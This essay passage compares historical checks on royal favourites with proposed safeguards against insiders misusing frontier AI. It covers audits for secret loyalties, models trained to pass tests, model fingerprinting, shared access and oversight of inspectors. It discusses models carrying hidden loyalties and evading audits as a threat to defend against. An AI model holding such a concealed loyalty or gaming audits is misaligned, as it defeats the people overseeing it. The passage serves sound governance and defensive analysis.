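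The warning came true after James died. In February 1626 Charles, now king, called a parliament because he needed money for his war with Spain. The Commons were willing to offer taxes but wanted to deal with Buckingham first. Charles replied in March that he would not allow them to question his servants, least of all those close to him.

The Commons presented their charges to the Lords on 8 and 10 May. Several concerned Buckingham's monopoly of favour. The Commons accused him of holding too many offices, buying two of them and getting titles for his relatives. They also accused him of failing to protect English shipping, extorting £10,000 from the East India Company and giving James medicine in his last illness without the doctors' approval. Charles sent two of the leading speakers, Sir John Eliot and Sir Dudley Digges, to the Tower of London. The Commons refused to do any business without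 them, and Charles released both within days.

Buckingham answered the charges on 8 June. The Lords never reached a verdict, because Charles dissolved Parliament a week later. He lost the taxes, so he demanded loans from his subjects and imprisoned some of those who refused to pay. When he had to call another parliament in 1628, it made him accept the Petition of Right, which condemned both practices. Buckingham remained in favour until his murder that August.

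The impeachment failed to remove him, but the king had to give up a great deal to keep him. Forethought makes a similar case for AI safeguards that a powerful leader might later abolish. Other powerful people may resist, which makes the safeguards harder to abolish. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not dismantle well-established protections to do it.

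The case against Buckingham had three weaknesses that AI safeguards could share. The Commons had no clear standard for a favourite's conduct, so their charges mixed crimes with incompetence. Their evidence was poor, and they relied partly on "common fame", meaning what everybody said. Finally, the king, who was Buckingham's master, could end the trial.

A published model specification would help by giving outsiders a standard to judge a model against. If it required the model to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, anyone could see that a model serving only its company's head had broken the rules. Audits for secret loyalties would help provide evidence of such violations. Test answers alone are not enough, because somebody may have trained the model to pass the tests. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have access to the model's internals, training data and training code, and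 the history of changes to that code.

It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone altered the model later, but it would not reveal a loyalty added during training. If companies refuse to give outsiders full access, Forethought proposes that internal teams do the deeper audits instead, which would leave the most sensitive questions to people who may work for the suspect.

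England solved the third problem slowly. In 1679 the Commons refused to let a royal pardon stop the impeachment of the earl of Danby, and the Act of Settlement later made this rule law. After 1689 the crown needed money from Parliament nearly every year, so a king could no longer simply dismiss it. Ministers gradually began to resign when they lost the Commons' support, without anyone having to prove a crime. This was much quicker than impeachment. The Lords tried Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal, from 1788 to 1795 before acquitting him.

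The European Union has the nearest equivalent for AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A chief executive can't dissolve the Commission, though he could threaten to leave the European market. The Act also exempts research and testing before release. Depending on how courts read it, this exemption could leave the Commission without power over models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones an insider would be most likely to abuse.

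### The queen's ladies in 1839

Britain also tried to stop people who served the monarch privately from influencing the government. This was difficult because ministers had long used posts in the royal household to reward their supporters in Parliament. In 1782 Parliament abolished many of these posts and restricted what the crown could spend on pensions. Household servants lost much of their political importance, but party politics still played some part in the royal household.

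In May 1839 the Whig prime minister, Lord Melbourne, resigned after nearly losing a vote in the Commons. Queen Victoria, who was 19, asked the Conservative Robert Peel to form a government. Peel had no majority and wanted a public sign of her confidence. Many of her ladies of the bedchamber were wives or relatives of Whig politicians, so he asked her to replace some of them. She refused to replace any, so Peel declined to take office, and Melbourne returned as prime minister for two more years.

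These women could not sit in Parliament or become ministers, and there is little sign that they were running the country. Still, the queen kept the prime minister she liked by refusing to change her companions. Melbourne had more private influence on her than they did, since he also acted as her secretary and spent hours with her almost every day. When the Conservatives won the 1841 election, three of the leading Whig ladies did resign this time, under a deal Prince Albert had arranged with Peel. The queen lost some freedom to choose her own company, which was probably a small sacrifice for letting elections decide who governed.

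A similar problem would arise if public bodies could use the best AI only through its controllers' private circle. A parliament that had to ask the president's staff for analysis of the president's budget would be in a weaker position than Peel. Forethought wants wide access to AI that is good at political and military strategy, with public access if possible. If public access is too dangerous, Forethought would still include the company's employees and board, auditors, all the political parties and foreign governments. An opposition party could then ask its own AI whether a proposed emergency law would make a coup easier.

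### Wider access and the risk of misuse

Sharing access weakens insiders, but it also gives thieves and terrorists more places to attack. Suppose each institution with access would notice an insider's abuse half the time, and each has a 1% chance per year of letting someone steal or misuse its access. With one institution, half of all abuses go unnoticed. With five, only 3% do, and the yearly chance of at least one theft or misuse is about 5%. With 50, almost no abuse goes unnoticed, but the chance of theft or misuse rises to 39%.

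Judging from these invented numbers, the first few independent institutions seem to provide most of the protection against insiders, while the danger from outsiders keeps growing as more are added. A parliament, a court's technical staff, a rival party, an auditor and an allied government might count as five independent institutions, but five companies that all depend on the same government contract would not.

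The kind of access matters as well. If an institution uses a model on the developer's computers and its password is stolen, the developer can cut off access. The developer can't do that with a stolen copy of the model. Sharing access therefore shouldn't usually involve handing out copies, although an institution that depends on the developer's computers could also be cut off during a political dispute.

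Forethought makes separate recommendations for each dangerous AI ability. Few people should have access to AI that designs weapons, and several government bodies should oversee it. Several parties should monitor how defenders use their early access to AI that finds software flaws. Employees and auditors should share access to AI that does AI research, so that no one person can use it to hide a loyalty. Forethought strongly advises against giving a dangerous ability to just one actor. Denying everyone access would also be risky if a single insider could bypass the restriction.

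Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The pause reduces the risk of attacks by outsiders. But if staff keep using the withheld models, it also widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else can do, so staff need closer supervision during a longer pause.

### Amodei's proposed law and its critics

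Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law with five elements. Parekh summarises them as follows:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further internal training.
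3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching progress on safety and security.

The first three would help most against the abuse of power, because they cover models before the public sees them. None of the five is mainly about who may give a model orders, so even a company that complied fully might let its chief executive use the system alone. The outline would need something like Forethought's rule on shared authorisation to prevent that.

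Anthropic's advocacy for regulation has led some critics to accuse it of "regulatory capture", meaning that it shapes rules to suit itself, as Amodei (2026) acknowledged in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The complaint has some merit, since a law that slowed every developer equally could preserve the leader's advantage. But the rules he outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not put small firms out of business, and testers could block Anthropic's models as well.

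Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Buckingham similarly supported impeachment while it threatened somebody else. Karpf's point is a good reason not to let Amodei decide the details, but it doesn't show that outside inspection is a bad idea.

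Others think Amodei is asking for far too little. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, although he recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). During the wait, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver needs to stop. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

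Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, which he calls a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He describes these voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them as easily as Charles I ended the parliament of 1626.

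### What is in force and what is only on paper

American AI companies have mostly made promises rather than come under new laws. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with four levels of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier that month, he and Congress had shown little hurry to legislate, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

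| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Who adopted or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Official evaluation of models, limits on sale, fines | Law | European Union |
| Publication of some safety information | Law | California and New York |
| Published model specifications | Voluntary | OpenAI and Anthropic; Microsoft has a draft |
| Outside evaluators and board oversight | Voluntary promise | The six signers of the accord |
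| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Begun voluntarily | Anthropic |
| Power to block internal training, and a 60-to-90-day wait | Proposal | Amodei |
| Consent of Congress to major government AI systems | Proposal | Institute for Law & AI |
| Several approvals for military AI, full audits for secret loyalties | Proposal | Forethought |

Passing a law would not be enough either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A developer with a dangerous model could therefore benefit if the centre had too few staff to finish on time.

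### Who would watch the inspectors

Inspection is itself a form of access. An evaluator with an employee's privileges could sell secrets, help a friend steal a model or warn investors of bad news. He might also write favourable reports in the hope of a job at the company he inspects.

In Ming China, creating new spy agencies gave nobody except the emperor or his favourite a way to check the old ones, because each agency reported privately to one of those two. In 1420 the Yongle emperor set up the Eastern Depot, an agency of palace eunuchs who spied on officials. Later emperors allowed a second agency, and around 1508 the powerful eunuch Liu Jin created a third that could investigate the other two. In the 1620s the eunuch Wei Zhongxian used the Eastern Depot to torture and kill his critics while the young emperor left government to him.

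Anthropic has proposed rules to prevent lenient inspections of AI developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators could not have financial ties to developers, and a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. Whoever ran that system would also become a gatekeeper, and companies would compete to influence them.

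The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessments could be faster and more independent of the companies. But a president who wanted a dominant AI for himself could use his inspectors to get it, and the June order against Anthropic showed how quickly officials can act against a developer.

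Inspectors would be safer if, like the Korean historians, they could read everything but change nothing. They could still leak what they read, but they could not insert a secret loyalty into a model. A second team should log and review what the inspectors look at. The two teams should answer to different people, perhaps one to the government and the other to a committee of Parliament or Congress that includes the opposition. Then, if a president dismissed the team that answered to him, the other could still speak out.
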